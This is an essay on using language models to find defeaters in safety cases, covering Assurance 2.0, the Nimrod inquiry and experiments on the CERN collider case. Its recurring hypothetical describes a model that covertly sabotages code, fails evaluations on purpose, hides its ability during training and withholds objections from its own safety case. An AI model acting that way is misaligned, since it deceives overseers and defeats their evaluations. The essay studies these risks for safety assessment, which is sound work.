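# Using AI systems to find defeaters in safety cases, and the circularity problem

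## Safety cases, defeaters and why authors miss them

A safety case, also called an assurance case, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965, and the aerospace, automotive and healthcare industries also use it (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). Safety cases are newer in AI. The UK's AI Security Institute made them a research topic in 2024, and the AI companies Anthropic and Google DeepMind have written them into their safety frameworks.

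A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or an inference in a safety case. Finding defeaters has mostly been a job for people, who read the case and argue over it. Language models can now do part of that job. *CoDefeater* (2024) and similar experiments tested them on engineering cases, and there are plans to use them on cases about AI models as well. In those cases, the model looking for defeaters may be the one whose safety is in question, which makes it hard to know how much to trust its objections or its failure to raise any.

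### How the parts fit together

A safety case starts from its conclusion, a top claim that the authors break into smaller claims until every branch ends in evidence such as a test result, an inspection or a log. Each claim is inferred from the claims or evidence beneath it, but authors often leave the inference unwritten.

*Eliminative Induction* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2013) works through a small case about a medical device's keypad. The main claim is that the designers have dealt with entry errors that the keypad might cause. Three smaller claims support it: users will rarely press two keys at once, the markings are unambiguous, and a single press will rarely register twice. The evidence for the markings is a design review that found no ambiguities and a set of logs with no user errors. The usual diagram leaves out the rule that connects the smaller claims to the main one: if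 the designers have dealt with every design error they identified, they have dealt with the errors the keypad might cause. The rule looks weaker once it is written down, because nothing in the case shows that the designers identified every error.

Three notations are common. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a diagram with claims in rectangles, argument strategies in parallelograms and evidence in circles. Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) is a tree of claims, connected by explicit argument steps and supported by evidence. Eliminative argumentation instead builds confidence in a claim by listing the reasons it might be false and removing them one by one.

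### Rebutting, undermining and undercutting

Engineers took the idea of a defeater from philosophy. John Pollock defined a rebutting defeater this way: if P is a reason, but not a conclusive one, for believing Q, then R is a rebutting defeater if it is a reason for denying Q. His taxonomy has two kinds of defeater. Goodenough and colleagues use three, which they illustrate with the argument "Tweety is a bird, so Tweety can fly". A rebutting defeater challenges the conclusion, for example by pointing out that Tweety is a penguin. An undermining defeater challenges the evidence, for example by pointing out that Tweety is a bat. An undercutting defeater challenges the step from the evidence to the conclusion. If Tweety belongs to a species that flies but is too young to do so, the premise is true and the conclusion is still open.

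A successful rebuttal gives a reason to think the claim is false, but a successful undermining or undercutting defeater only removes the authors' reason for believing the claim, which may well still be true.

A defeater is different from a hazard, which Feakins and colleagues define in the standard way as a "potential source of harm". A hazard belongs to the system and its surroundings, and it exists whether or not anyone writes a safety case. Fuel near a hot pipe is a hazard. "The inspectors looked at only half of the pipes" is an undermining defeater, because it weakens the evidence for safety without making the pipes more dangerous. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) draws the analogy that a defeater is to an argument what a hazard is to a system. A hazard can also give rise to a defeater. As *Confidence About Evidence and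 Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) notes, an overlooked hazard contradicts the claim that the system is safe, so discovering it supplies a rebutting defeater. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from drones, where "unexpected wind shear or turbulence" at higher altitudes challenges the claim that the aircraft can fly safely in the current wind.

### A small alignment example

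Suppose a developer wants to use a new model inside the company to write code and run experiments. The top claim of the safety case is that the model cannot covertly sabotage its developer, for instance by planting a flaw in the company's code without anybody noticing. The evidence is that the model failed every evaluation task that required it to carry out such sabotage while a monitor watched. The authors infer, perhaps without writing it down, that a model that fails these tasks could not covertly sabotage the developer in real use.

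Goodenough and colleagues begin rebutting and undercutting defeaters with "Unless" and undermining defeaters with "But". There is an obvious candidate defeater of each kind here.

- Rebutting: Unless the model has already hidden a flaw in the company's code, which an engineer came across by accident weeks later.
- Undermining: But the evaluators tested an earlier version of the model than the one the company means to use.
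- Undercutting: Unless the model recognised the tasks as tests and failed them on purpose.

The undercutting defeater is harder to check than the others. An engineer can search for past incidents and look up which version the evaluators tested. But whether the model failed on purpose depends on what it was aiming at, and a table of scores can't show that, even if the scores are accurate.

Bloomfield and colleagues advise authors to ask how much more likely the evidence E is if the claim C is true than if it is false. One measure of this, due to the statistician I. J. Good, is log [P(E | C) / P(E | ¬C)]. As an invented example, suppose a model that is unable to sabotage fails the whole set of tasks with probability 0.95, and a capable model doing its best fails the whole set with probability 0.05. The ratio is 19, so the failures strongly support the claim that the model is unable to sabotage.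 But if a capable model hides its ability and so also fails with probability 0.95, the ratio falls to 1 and its logarithm to 0, and the failures no longer support the claim even though they were recorded correctly.

### Defeating a defeater

A defeater is itself a claim, so it can have defeaters of its own. The most careful rules for handling defeaters come from Assurance 2.0, a stricter descendant of CAE that the engineers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed. Every claim in an Assurance 2.0 case is marked true, false or unsupported. As soon as a reviewer attaches a doubt to a claim, that claim and every claim that rests on it, up to the top, become unsupported, even if nobody has looked into the doubt yet.

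Somebody then has to investigate the doubt. If it holds up, the defeater is "sustained", and the authors must repair the argument, and perhaps the system too, or openly accept the residual risk if it is small enough. A sustained defeater normally leaves the claim unsupported but doesn't prove it false, since a claim can be true even if the argument for it is flawed. If the doubt does not hold up, the defeater is "refuted". One way to refute it is with a second-level defeater, which challenges the original defeater or something it relies on. The claim is then supported again, and the refuted defeater stays on file for later readers who may have the same doubt.

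Bloomfield and colleagues illustrate this with an electric light. An electrician argues that a new light works because the bulb, the switch and the wiring are all in order. A defeater is that each may be in order today but fail soon afterwards. The electrician can reply that the bulb is an LED and will last, but that doesn't address the switch or the wiring, so the doubt remains and the top claim is still unsupported. It would be sensible to rewrite the case to cover whether all three will keep working.

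In the sabotage example, the company might respond to the objection that the model is failing deliberately by training it hard on similar tasks, rewarding success, and showing that it still fails. That would be a second-level defeater. A third-level defeater is easy to think of, since a model that deliberately hides its ability might also do so during the training.

### When to stop

Goodenough and colleagues concede that in principle doubts can go on for ever. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) proposes stopping at indefeasible confidence, which requires authors and reviewers to have considered and countered all reasonable doubts so thoroughly that they are confident no credible doubt remains that could change the decision. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies this rule to advanced AI, holding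 that a case is incomplete and does not support its top claim until reviewers have either dismissed each potential defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt.

A safety case can be indefeasible without being certain. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a system built to survive two faults, which may one day have three. They also let people attach probabilities to a finished case. Their cautious default is to add up the doubts in the supporting claims, so four claims at 95 per cent each leave the claim above them at 80 per cent.

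The harder problem is that people can only counter doubts that somebody has raised. Goodenough and colleagues express confidence as i|n, where i is the number of doubts removed and n is the number identified. For the claim that the keypad markings are unambiguous, they reach 4|6. The two remaining doubts are that the test users and the conditions of use may have been untypical. A reviewer who never thought of those two would have reported 4|4, full confidence, on the same evidence. Goodenough and colleagues reply that n matters little and that the number of remaining doubts matters more. That is reasonable, but the number of remaining doubts also leaves out any that nobody has identified.

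The value of a review therefore depends on its coverage, the share of a case's serious defeaters that it finds. The formal methods offer limited help with finding them. Bloomfield and colleagues explain at length what to do with a defeater but expressly leave the systematic search for defeaters to another document. Gohar and colleagues, who surveyed 46 papers, call current practice largely ad hoc.

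### Confirmation bias and the Nimrod

A safety case's authors are usually best placed to search for defeaters because they know the system. They are also the people most likely to believe the conclusion, since they chose the tests and wrote the inferences, and their employer is waiting to ship. Even honest authors can then fall into confirmation bias, the habit of seeking and favouring evidence for what one already thinks. Bloomfield and Rushby explicitly warn developers against this bias.

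The standard cautionary tale is the loss of the RAF's Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft. On 2 September 2006 it caught fire in mid-air over Helmand, Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the fuselage with no automatic fire suppression. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had completed a safety case for the Nimrod only the year before, after nearly four years' work and at a cost of more than £400,000, according to passages from the official inquiry quoted in the London Review of Books article *Normalisation of deviance*.

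Charles Haddon-Cave led that inquiry, whose report the government published as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). It found a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The undercutting defeaters for this argument were easy to see, and Haddon-Cave (2017) lists the facts behind them in a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*. The aircraft were ageing, and the RAF had been flying them much harder since the late 1990s. Fuel had also leaked in the 1970s and 1980s without causing alarm. The engineers and crews at the Nimrod's home base might have pointed this out, but they had no part in drawing up the case and few of them knew it existed.

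In the Nimrod safety case, the authors had not closed off or properly mitigated 40 per cent of the risks, including the fatal one. The case was still accepted as complete at a PowerPoint session. Under the rules of Assurance 2.0, a single open doubt of that sort would have left the top claim unsupported.

Haddon-Cave attributes these failures only partly to bias. He also blames outsourcing, excessive length, and auditors who checked the process but not the substance. But the dozen faults he finds in military safety cases generally include "self-fulfilling prophesies", in which authors set out to argue that an aircraft was safe when they should have asked what might make it unsafe. The Nimrod was not an isolated case, since the earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had heard several of the same complaints about railway safety cases.

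He still thought safety cases invaluable, but proposed bringing them in-house and renaming them "Risk Cases" so that nobody would start by assuming safety. According to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence considered the idea but rejected it. Eliminative argumentation attempts something similar through its notation, which requires authors to start from "the system is unsafe" and refute it. Bloomfield and colleagues prefer positive arguments but accept that the contrary form can help counter complacency. Under any name or notation, however, authors can still list weak doubts and refute them. Preventing this requires a critic with no stake in the case's success, either an outside reviewer or, possibly, a machine.

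### What changes when the subject is an AI model

An alignment case argues either that a model is not misaligned, meaning that it does not pursue aims its developers did not intend, or that it could do no serious harm if it were. Unlike the temperature of a pipe, misalignment has no agreed measure, unit or threshold. Feakins and colleagues point out that it is unclear even which hazardous events an AI developer should identify, and that the field has no established standards from which to derive safety requirements. Authors therefore use indirect evidence, such as a model's failure at sabotage tasks, and each piece of it adds an inference that could be undercut.

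Bloomfield and Rushby see a deeper obstacle. A safety case can only set out reasons for safety that the designers have already built in, and machine learning systems may lack the structure and design that would supply such reasons. Feakins and colleagues are more hopeful. They think that much of safety engineering carries over to AI, and they fault AI researchers for neglecting too much of it. Too many alignment cases, in their view, amount to saying at the point of release that the developer looked for problems and found none, whereas an aircraft is safe because of decisions its makers took throughout design. By that standard the sabotage case above is weak, and evidence from training and from use after release would strengthen it. It is less clear how much this evidence would help, because nobody can say what a given training decision does to a model's aims as confidently as an aircraft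 designer can say what a barrier between fuel and a hot pipe does.

The other difference, which has no counterpart in engineering, is that the subject of an alignment case can read and write arguments. A fuel pipe behaves the same way whether or not anyone is writing a safety case about it, but a model may have read descriptions of its own evaluations in its training data and may recognise a test when it is given one. Its developer may also ask it to draft part of the case or criticise the whole. Human authors probably miss defeaters through haste, ignorance or bias. A model that reviews its own case might also find a defeater and withhold it. In the sabotage example, the most important defeater is that the model failed the tasks on purpose, and a model that had done so would have good reason not to report it.

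## How language models generate defeaters, and what they found

The idea of using a language model to criticise a safety case dates from 2023. *Supporting Assurance Case Development Using Generative AI* starts from the weakness noted above, that engineers may not think of every relevant doubt, and proposes that a generative model might suggest some of the doubts they miss. It reports no experiment. By the end of 2024, at least three research groups had tried this. The models they used are now several generations old, but their results are still most of what anyone has measured.

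All three groups used the same safety case, for the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. The collider sends beams of particles round a 27-kilometre ring at nearly the speed of light, and a stray beam can wreck the equipment. A machine protection system monitors the beams and dumps them into a large block of graphite as soon as it detects a problem. Its parts communicate through a signal called the beam permit. The collider may run while the permit is present, and the system must dump the beams once any part withdraws it.

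*Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases* (Viger, Joyce and colleagues, 2025) describes how four people wrote the case in about three months, working from eight papers and four technical reports, all public. Three were engineers at Critical Systems Labs, a Canadian safety consultancy. The case has 506 nodes (claims, defeaters, pieces of evidence and so on), which is medium-sized by industrial standards. Researchers keep returning to it because it is public and companies rarely publish their safety cases.

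### The procedure, step by step

An analyst first chooses a claim. One claim in the CERN case is that the interlock system, which collects the permits, will signal a lost permit to the dumping system in less than 100 microseconds.

The analyst then turns that part of the diagram into text. In *Using GPT-4 Turbo To Automatically Identify Defeaters In Assurance Cases*, Khakzad Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues did this by hand, giving each element a type, a number and a pointer to the element it supports or attacks. They warn that copying by hand can introduce errors. The analyst may also add context (background information about the system).

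The prompt gives the model the role of an assistant, defines the elements of eliminative argumentation, and explains which kind of defeater can attach to which element. In some runs it also includes a worked example, which pairs the claim that a light turns on with the defeater "Unless the bulb is defective". The model has to go through the elements one at a time, reasoning step by step, and return its defeaters in the same format as the input.

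The output is a list of candidate defeaters. For comparison, the human-written CERN case attaches four defeaters to the 100-microsecond claim. One is that damage to the loop carrying the permit interferes with the message, and another is that a controller loses power.

Analysts then sort the candidate defeaters and reject those that are irrelevant or that the case already addresses. Gohar and colleagues propose keeping the rejected ones on file, as Assurance 2.0 does, and recording who or what raised each defeater and against which version of the system.

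Finally, the authors revise the case and begin again, because every repair adds claims that may have defeaters of their own. It is not obvious which parts to resubmit, since a small change to the system can affect distant branches of the argument. In *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, a talk to software certification specialists, Viger (2025) also reported a preliminary test of models on this task. The models did well at tracing the effects of very constrained changes, such as replacing every instance of one argument pattern with another. Evaluation on broader changes was still under way.

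### CoDefeater and the unstated assumption

*CoDefeater* tested whether GPT-3.5 could find defeaters for claims from two safety cases without being given any example defeaters. The CERN case had about 60 claims with 103 known defeaters, and a small case about a drone's battery had 6 claims with 20. The researchers judged that GPT-3.5's output fully matched over half of the known defeaters, partly matched over a third and missed 17.

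That is a good score for an old model with so little help, but some of the known defeaters are easy to match. One of the four attached to the 100-microsecond claim is that the message takes 100 microseconds or longer, which only negates the claim. A model could produce it without knowing anything about particle accelerators, and it would count as much as a defeater that took an engineer a week to find.

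The known defeaters were also not new to CERN. Critical Systems Labs (2023) reported that writing the case revealed no previously unknown vulnerabilities, though it did expose gaps in the public documentation. CERN's experts later confirmed every defeater in the case and added only a handful, so the list is good. But a model that found every defeater on the list would only have matched a competent team of outside reviewers, and would not have revealed any danger that CERN had overlooked.

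The list for the drone battery was less complete. GPT-3.5 produced five plausible defeaters missing from it, along with some far-fetched ones that an analyst would have to throw out. The five are encouraging, because the purpose of using a model is to find defeaters that people missed. They also show that the share of known defeaters a model matches doesn't measure its coverage, since nobody had a full list of the serious defeaters even for a case with six claims.

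GPT-3.5's failures were typically on defeaters that challenge an assumption the case never states. *CoDefeater* gives an example involving a 10 MHz signal in the CERN system. To illustrate the difficulty with an invented claim, suppose the beams may circulate as long as a controller receives a 10 MHz signal, because the signal means that every subsystem has given its permission. Someone working from the wording of the claim will ask whether the signal could be late, too weak or missing. The claim also depends on nothing else producing a 10 MHz signal, but its wording gives the reader no reason to ask about that. To raise this objection, a critic has to reconstruct the reasoning that links the signal to the permission and notice the missing step.

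Safety cases about AI models have many such steps. The sabotage case in the previous section, for instance, assumed that the model was trying to succeed at the tasks it failed. A current model could probably generate a defeater for that assumption from its training data, since AI researchers have written about it so much. GPT-3.5's failures are more worrying for assumptions specific to one developer's tests or tools, because nobody has written about them yet.

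### GPT-4 Turbo knew the notation better than the job

In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases*, Khakzad Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues (2023) quizzed GPT-4 Turbo on eliminative argumentation before giving it any real cases. The quiz had 22 questions on topics such as the types of defeater and how to word a claim. Two researchers marked the answers from 1 (totally correct) to 5 (incorrect), and the average was 1.40, which the team compared to a grade of A. The score is less impressive than it sounds, because the answers to such quizzes are in manuals available online. Two NASA safety engineers, Graydon and Lehman (2025), raise this objection in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*.

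The follow-up experiment was a better test. It used nine argument fragments containing 20 known defeaters between them. Eight fragments came from the CERN case and one from an air traffic control case. GPT-4 Turbo generated defeaters for the fragments under four conditions, with or without a worked example and with or without background on the system. Two assessors rated how reasonable its defeaters were, from 1 (totally reasonable) to 5 (unreasonable). The team also scored how similar in meaning the model's defeaters were to the known ones, where 1 is identical.

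| Worked example | Background on the system | Average rating (1 is best, 5 is worst) | Similarity in meaning to known defeaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 4.72 | 0.63 |
| Yes | No | 2.94 | 0.64 |
| No | Yes | 4.00 | 0.57 |
| Yes | Yes | 3.89 | 0.60 |

A single example about a light bulb improved the ratings far more than any information about the collider did. Background information helped a little without an example but made the ratings worse with one. Nine fragments are too few to conclude that critics should know less about the system, and the assessors agreed with each other only moderately.

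The top two rows of the table have almost the same similarity scores, yet the assessors found one set of defeaters close to unreasonable and the other moderately reasonable. This means the similarity score doesn't measure what experienced people look for in an objection.

Khakzad Shahandashti and colleagues call the quality of their results "relatively moderate". In the abstract of a later thesis, *Examining the Effectiveness of Generative Artificial Intelligence for the Identification of Defeaters*, the lead researcher, Khakzad Shahandashti (2024), claims "effective proficiency" for the same model at the same task. The earlier description fits the numbers better, but it is still a little generous, since three of the four conditions averaged 3.89 or worse.

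The known defeaters limit what the experiment can show. The team labelled 16 of the 20 as rebutting, two as undermining and two as undercutting. One of the two undercutting defeaters is that communications between the subsystems fail, which is a fault in the machine rather than a flaw in the reasoning. Graydon and Lehman make the same complaint about the published research in general. They say some of its "defeaters" are failure conditions, such as a loss of power, which an ordinary safety analysis should find anyway, and they ask whether a search for defeaters adds to that analysis or repeats it. The experiments don't answer that question, and they show very little about undercutting defeaters, which matter most when the evidence is a set of test scores from an AI model.

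### AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation

The 2023 proposal became a working method the following year. In *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (2024), Viger, Murphy and colleagues generated 171 defeaters for two industrial cases, the CERN case and one about adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the vehicle in front. Khakzad Shahandashti and colleagues describe the 2023 proposal as a plan to use GPT-4, but Viger does not name a model in the talk on the finished method.

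Each defeater has to include what the flaw is, where in the argument it lies and why it matters. This requirement addresses vagueness, a common problem in machine-written criticism. Viger gives the example of an objection that some factor, somewhere in the cruise control case, might not have received enough consideration. Such an objection is useless because it applies to every safety case.

A defeater can follow the format and still lack substance. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) reprints one of the cruise control defeaters. Its "what" is that the effectiveness of the radar and machine learning system is uncertain. Its "where" is the reliance on a system whose workings nobody has analysed. Its "why" is that such a system may fail in ways nobody can predict or prevent. The reason is sensible, but an engineer would still have to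 work out which claim the defeater challenges.

According to Viger, about 52 per cent of the 171 defeaters were concrete in all three parts, and only about 5 per cent were too irrelevant or incoherent to repair. The developers of the two cases confirmed 25 per cent as reasonable doubts or real errors in the argument. Even if all of these roughly 43 defeaters were among the 89 or so that were fully concrete, the developers left more than half of the concrete ones unconfirmed. A concrete defeater can still be wrong, or the case may already address it.

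Whether 25 per cent is a good yield depends on how serious the 43 defeaters were. Reading 171 short objections takes little time compared with three months of engineering, and finding one serious error would far more than justify the effort. But the percentage counts trivial and fatal gaps equally. It also depends on the judgement of the developers, who know the cases best but may be too ready to dismiss doubts about their own work. The expert reviewers who scored the same defeaters often disagreed with each other.

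In a separate user study, eight practitioners used the method while developing safety cases and added about 32 per cent of the model's defeaters to them. They found the defeaters clear and quick to review. The method was especially useful as a sanity check after a first pass by hand. That order also seems wise because people who read the model's list first may find it harder to think of anything that isn't on it.

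The study also compared what people and the model found. The model alone identified about 30 per cent of the defeaters, and the people alone identified about 23 per cent. If both figures are shares of one combined list, people and model both found the other 47 per cent, and a rough estimate of what they all missed is possible. Ecologists use the same trick to count fish in a lake, by catching a sample twice and seeing how many fish turn up both times. For every 100 defeaters on the list, the people found H = 70, the model found M = 77 and both found B = 47. The estimated total is

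N ≈ H × M / B = 70 × 77 / 47 ≈ 115,

so roughly 15 more would have escaped everyone. The estimate assumes that whether the people found a defeater had no bearing on whether the model did. In practice some defeaters are harder for everybody, and an unstated assumption is likely to be one of them, so the true number is probably higher.

### Does a false alarm do any harm?

Viger argues that finding defeaters is an unusually safe use for a language model. If the model invents a reason to doubt a system, an engineer will look into it and find that it was nothing, so the result is some excess caution. An invented reason to trust the system is dangerous because someone may believe it. On this view, the model should support manual search, not replace it.

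This is right about a single false objection, provided that the engineers investigate it. Graydon and Lehman are less sure that they will. Checking a machine's output is a different task from thinking up objections, and nobody knows how well people do that checking. Thinking up objections is also the hard part, and they worry that automation will make it more tempting to cut that thinking short. A team might work through the model's long list and never search for objections itself. It can then become falsely confident because of what the list leaves out, even if every item on it is a fair question.

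They also point out that if a model has absorbed common patterns of defeater from its training data, somebody could write those patterns into a checklist for engineers to use instead of the model. None of the experiments above compared a model with engineers using such a checklist. Graydon and Lehman surveyed 14 works on language models and assurance arguments, six of them on generating defeaters. They concluded that the studies had not demonstrated efficacy and that the examples were small academic ones. The second criticism applies to a drone battery case with six claims, but it applies less well to the CERN case, which concerns a real machine. However, Khakzad Shahandashti and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo on fragments of that case.

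### One claim or the whole argument

A model given only one claim can look for ways that claim might be false, but it needs the rest of the argument to find what is missing. Viger's example of a useful defeater is that the cruise control case does not consider whether the system can handle incorrect sensor inputs, which suggests that the test objectives supporting one claim are incomplete. Nobody could responsibly raise that objection after reading only that claim, because another branch of the case might address faulty sensors.

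The same goes for objections to an inference. In the keypad example from the previous section, a critic has to see both the smaller claims and the main one to notice the weak step between them. A critic who sees more of the case should also raise fewer objections that the case already answers elsewhere, which waste the analysts' time.

One of the CERN defeaters that Rohlinger and colleagues reprint is that the argument relies totally on the beam loss monitors to detect a dangerous loss of particles, and assumes they will always give timely warning. It cites "CHILD CLAIM 9", which suggests that the model had a list of sub-claims. This may well be a fair criticism of the written argument, but the collider has other protection. Viger and colleagues explain that the interlock system is connected to every system that could damage the machine and will dump the beams if one of them enters an unsafe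 state, before the monitors detect a problem. The monitors are an extra layer. A model can find from the text that an argument depends on one safeguard, but somebody who knows the machine has to judge whether the machine does too.

The most valuable objections may be those that involve more than one branch of the argument. When Critical Systems Labs presented the finished case, CERN's experts were particularly interested in the dependencies it had exposed between subsystems. Khakzad Shahandashti and colleagues concede that their own experiment could not test for such objections, because the model received each fragment in isolation. They varied the background information and the example, but not how much of the argument the model received. An industrial case can have thousands of connected nodes, and a model's performance on a single page does not establish how well it would perform on a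 case of that size.

### Had the models already read the answers?

A model that was trained on a safety case might reproduce its defeaters from memory. Graydon and Lehman raise this possibility for the published experiments generally, because the examples came from papers that predate the models' training cut-offs. Khakzad Shahandashti and colleagues acknowledge it for their own work. Both of their sources appeared in 2023, and GPT-4 Turbo's training data also ran into 2023. They argue that they had rewritten the fragments in a new format, so most of them would not have appeared in the training data in that form. This is weak protection, because a model can easily reproduce in one format what it learned in another.

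GPT-3.5 is an older model, so it is less likely to have been trained on the CERN case itself. But the case draws on public papers and reports about the collider, and a model trained on those would already have a good deal of information about how the machine can fail. Whether this makes the test unfair depends on its purpose. An engineer reviewing the collider would be expected to read the same papers, but a good result on the CERN case may be a poor guide to what a model will find for a new system with no public literature.

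The known results are consistent with some recall, but they don't prove it. If GPT-4 Turbo had memorised the CERN defeaters, one might expect it to have done better. The five new drone defeaters weren't in the drone case, so they can't have come from it, although a model could have picked up general knowledge about batteries elsewhere.

### No rerun with newer models

No one seems to have rerun these experiments with a model from 2025 or 2026. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) describes the existing approaches as promising but limited in coverage and dependent on human judgement. Much of the later work addresses related problems. In *LLMs as Judges* (2025), researchers had models review assurance cases as a whole, and human reviewers still needed to refine the results. Rohlinger and colleagues built an automatic scorer for defeaters and tested it on the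 171 from 2024. Gohar and colleagues, several of whom had worked on *CoDefeater*, turned to documenting defeaters that had already been found. In 2026 they were still citing the 2024 experiments on using language models to find defeaters.

Newer models would very probably match more of the known defeaters than GPT-3.5 did. It is harder to guess how much better they would be at noticing unstated assumptions, and the old test is no longer a good way to find out. The CERN case has been public for years, and Viger and colleagues have since published their 171 machine-generated defeaters with an assessment of each. A model trained after that may have been trained on all of this material. Khakzad Shahandashti and colleagues plan to use cases that are not publicly available in future work, which would be a fairer test, but they would first need a company willing to share a confidential safety case.

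## How to tell whether a machine-generated objection is any good

A test on a confidential safety case would still need someone to grade the model's answers, and the experiments so far graded them in ways that are hard to compare. Khakzad Shahandashti and colleagues rated how reasonable each defeater was, *CoDefeater* counted matches with a known list, and Viger, Murphy and colleagues asked the developers of the two cases which defeaters they accepted. An objection can score well on any of these measures and still be useless to the people deciding whether the system is safe.

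### Four ways an objection can fail

A useful objection is valid, relevant to the case, new, and serious enough to change the decision. The earlier case, about a model for internal use that failed a set of sabotage tasks, can illustrate how an objection might lack each of these qualities.

Suppose a critic objects that the evaluators ran each task only once. If the logs show ten runs per task, the objection is invalid. The critic might also object that members of the public could trick the model into misbehaving. This is a fair worry about many models, but it is irrelevant to one that only employees will use. An objection that the evaluators tested an earlier version is not new if the authors have already repeated the tasks on the final version. And if the critic points out that the evaluators mislabelled one log out of 200, that may be true, specific to this case and previously unnoticed,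 but it wouldn't change anybody's decision.

A workable standard is to count an objection as valid if it would weaken the argument if true, and nothing already known rules it out. Requiring it to be true would be too strict, because nobody may know for months whether the model failed the tasks on purpose, and that objection is worth raising now. How serious an objection is depends on the decision as well as the system. A doubt that is tolerable for a week's trial inside the company could be enough to stop a public release.

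Whoever applies these standards has to know a lot about the system, because someone who doesn't might well reject a realistic defeater and keep a far-fetched one. In the *CoDefeater* experiment, GPT-3.5 suggested that a drone might drain its battery by repeatedly dodging interference, such as attacks by birds. The researchers knew that birds often do attack drones, so they counted this as a useful new defeater. They classed some other suggestions, such as defeaters due to budget constraints, as far-fetched.

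### Precision and coverage

Two numbers describe a critic's whole list. Precision is the share of its objections that are good ones, and coverage is the share of the case's serious defeaters that it finds. If the critic lists L objections, G of them are good by all four standards, and the case has D such defeaters altogether, then

precision = G / L and coverage = G / D.

Precision can be measured in principle, because L is a finite list and someone can examine every objection on it. The nearest published figure is 25 per cent, the share of 171 defeaters that developers confirmed as reasonable doubts or errors. This figure only approximates precision, because a reasonable doubt need not be a serious one.

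Calculating coverage requires D, which includes the defeaters that nobody has thought of. If the two cases contained 60 doubts of the kind the developers confirmed, the model would have found about 43 of them, or 72 per cent. If they contained 400, it would have found 11 per cent. The list of 171 and the developers' verdicts would be the same either way.

*Supporting Assurance Case Development Using Generative AI* acknowledges that eliminative argumentation doesn't guarantee that engineers will identify every relevant defeater. Even a long list by experts is therefore only a lower bound on D. Graydon and Lehman make fun of studies that fault a model for not producing the "right number" of defeaters, because nobody knows that number. Researchers can estimate D from the overlap between reviewers' findings, or plant known flaws and count how many a critic finds, but neither method produces the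 full list.

Precision is easier to measure than coverage, but a safety review needs coverage more. A critic can raise its precision by keeping only the objections most likely to be right. In the sabotage case, the suggestion that the model failed on purpose is speculative and hard to confirm, so a developer who tuned a critic for precision might teach it to omit that objection.

### Two reviewers and 75 reasons

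The reviewers in Viger's project scored the "what", "where" and "why" of each defeater separately. Each part scored 0 if it was absent or didn't follow the format, 1 if it was present but generic, and 2 if it was specific and reasonable. Rohlinger and colleagues, who name the model as GPT-4, analysed two reviewers' scores. They count 172 defeaters, one more than Viger does: 75 from the cruise control case and 97 from the CERN case.

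The cruise control defeater from the previous section, about a radar and machine learning system that nobody has analysed, got 1 for "what" because the uncertainty is vague, 0 for "where" because it isn't tied to a particular claim, and 2 for "why". The CERN defeater about relying totally on the beam loss monitors got 2 for "what", 2 for "where" and only 1 for "why", because its account of how the monitors might fail is broad. It also leaves out the collider's other protection, but the scores don't cover that. Viger accepts this limit and describes informativeness as necessary but not sufficient for a useful defeater.

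The reviewers often disagreed even about these fairly modest questions. Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the share of items on which the raters agreed, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each assigned scores at random in the same proportions as in their actual ratings.

For the "why" part of the cruise control defeaters, the reviewers agreed on 42 out of 75, so p_o = 0.56. One reviewer gave a single 0, nineteen 1s and fifty-five 2s. The other gave a single 0, twenty-four 1s and fifty 2s. The agreement to expect by chance is therefore

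p_e = (1 × 1 + 19 × 24 + 55 × 50) / 75² = 3207 / 5625 ≈ 0.57013,

and

κ = (0.56 − 0.57013) / (1 − 0.57013) ≈ −0.024.

The two reviewers agreed about as often as they would have if their scores had been shuffled at random. That doesn't mean they were careless. Both gave mostly 2s, which makes chance agreement high and tends to keep kappa low. But they still differed on 33 of the 75 reasons, which is a lot when almost every score was a 1 or a 2.

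| Part of the defeater | Kappa, cruise control case | Kappa, CERN case |
|---|---|---|
| Where | 0.442 | 0.329 |
| What | 0.383 | 0.167 |
| Why | −0.024 | 0.147 |

In both cases, the reviewers agreed most on where the flaw was, which is close to a clerical question, and least on whether the reason given was any good. The reason matters most to whether an objection is valid and how serious it is.

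### Why CoDefeater's raters agreed so well

*CoDefeater* reports a much higher kappa of 0.81, but its raters had the easier task of judging whether a defeater from GPT-3.5 completely matched, partly matched or did not match one that people had already written. If the known defeater is "Unless there are incorrect readings" and the model suggests that badly calibrated sensors may give inaccurate readings, two people can quickly agree that these are close without knowing whether the sensors are badly calibrated or whether it would matter.

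The raters also met to discuss and finalise their labels, and the kappa calculation comes last in the published procedure. If they calculated kappa on the final labels, it partly measures how far the discussion brought them into agreement. Where they still differed over whether a match was complete or partial, they cautiously recorded it as partial.

So 0.81 shows that people can reliably compare two defeaters, but not that they can reliably judge a single one. The defeaters that didn't match anything most need judging, since a critic is only worth having if it finds what the authors missed. The researchers used a looser test for those, asking only whether each defeater could reasonably have been on the list.

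### Can a classifier settle the matter?

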